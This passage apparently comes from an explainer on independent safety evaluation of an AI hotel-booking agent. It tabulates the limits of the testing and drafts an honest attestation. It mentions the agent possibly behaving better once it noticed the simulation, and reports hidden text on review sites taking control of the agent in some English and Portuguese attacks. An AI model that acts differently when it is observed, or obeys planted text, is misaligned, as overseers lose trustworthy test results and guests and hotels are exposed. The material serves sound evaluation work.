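| Versions of the model saved during training | The developer refused on day 6, citing trade secrets, although its own risk team can use them | Offered to work in the developer's office, which the developer declined | Nothing about behavior that appeared and vanished during training |
| Live bookings | A mistake could cancel a real guest's room | Built a simulated hotel with invented guests | The agent may have noticed the simulation and behaved better |
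| Review sites | Their owners have not consented | Planted the text on its own copy of a site | Nothing about the sites' own filters |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The work needs vetted specialists | Nothing | Nothing about these dangers |
| Other languages | Time | Nothing | The agent may be weaker in some of them |

The committee of hotels would probably accept every reason except the first. The developer could have let the evaluator use the saved versions on a company laptop and checked the evaluator's notes, so someone should ask a follow-up question about the refusal before anyone signs a contract.

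The evaluator can then sign this sentence:

> We tested version 2.3 of the booking agent in a simulated hotel over 30 working days in May and June. The agent stayed within its permitted systems in all 600 runs. Hidden text took control of it in 5 of 200 English attacks and 9 of 100 Portuguese attacks after the developer's fix. Weekend alerts went unread until Monday. We could not examine the agent's training because the developer refused access. This statement lapses when the developer changes the model or its filters.

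The tester can't sign "Independent experts found the agent safe for hotels", though the developer's sales staff probably wanted that wording. The longer sentence is more useful to the hotel group, which could let the agent look up rooms and prices, keep passport numbers out of its reach, and ask the developer to have someone on duty at weekends.
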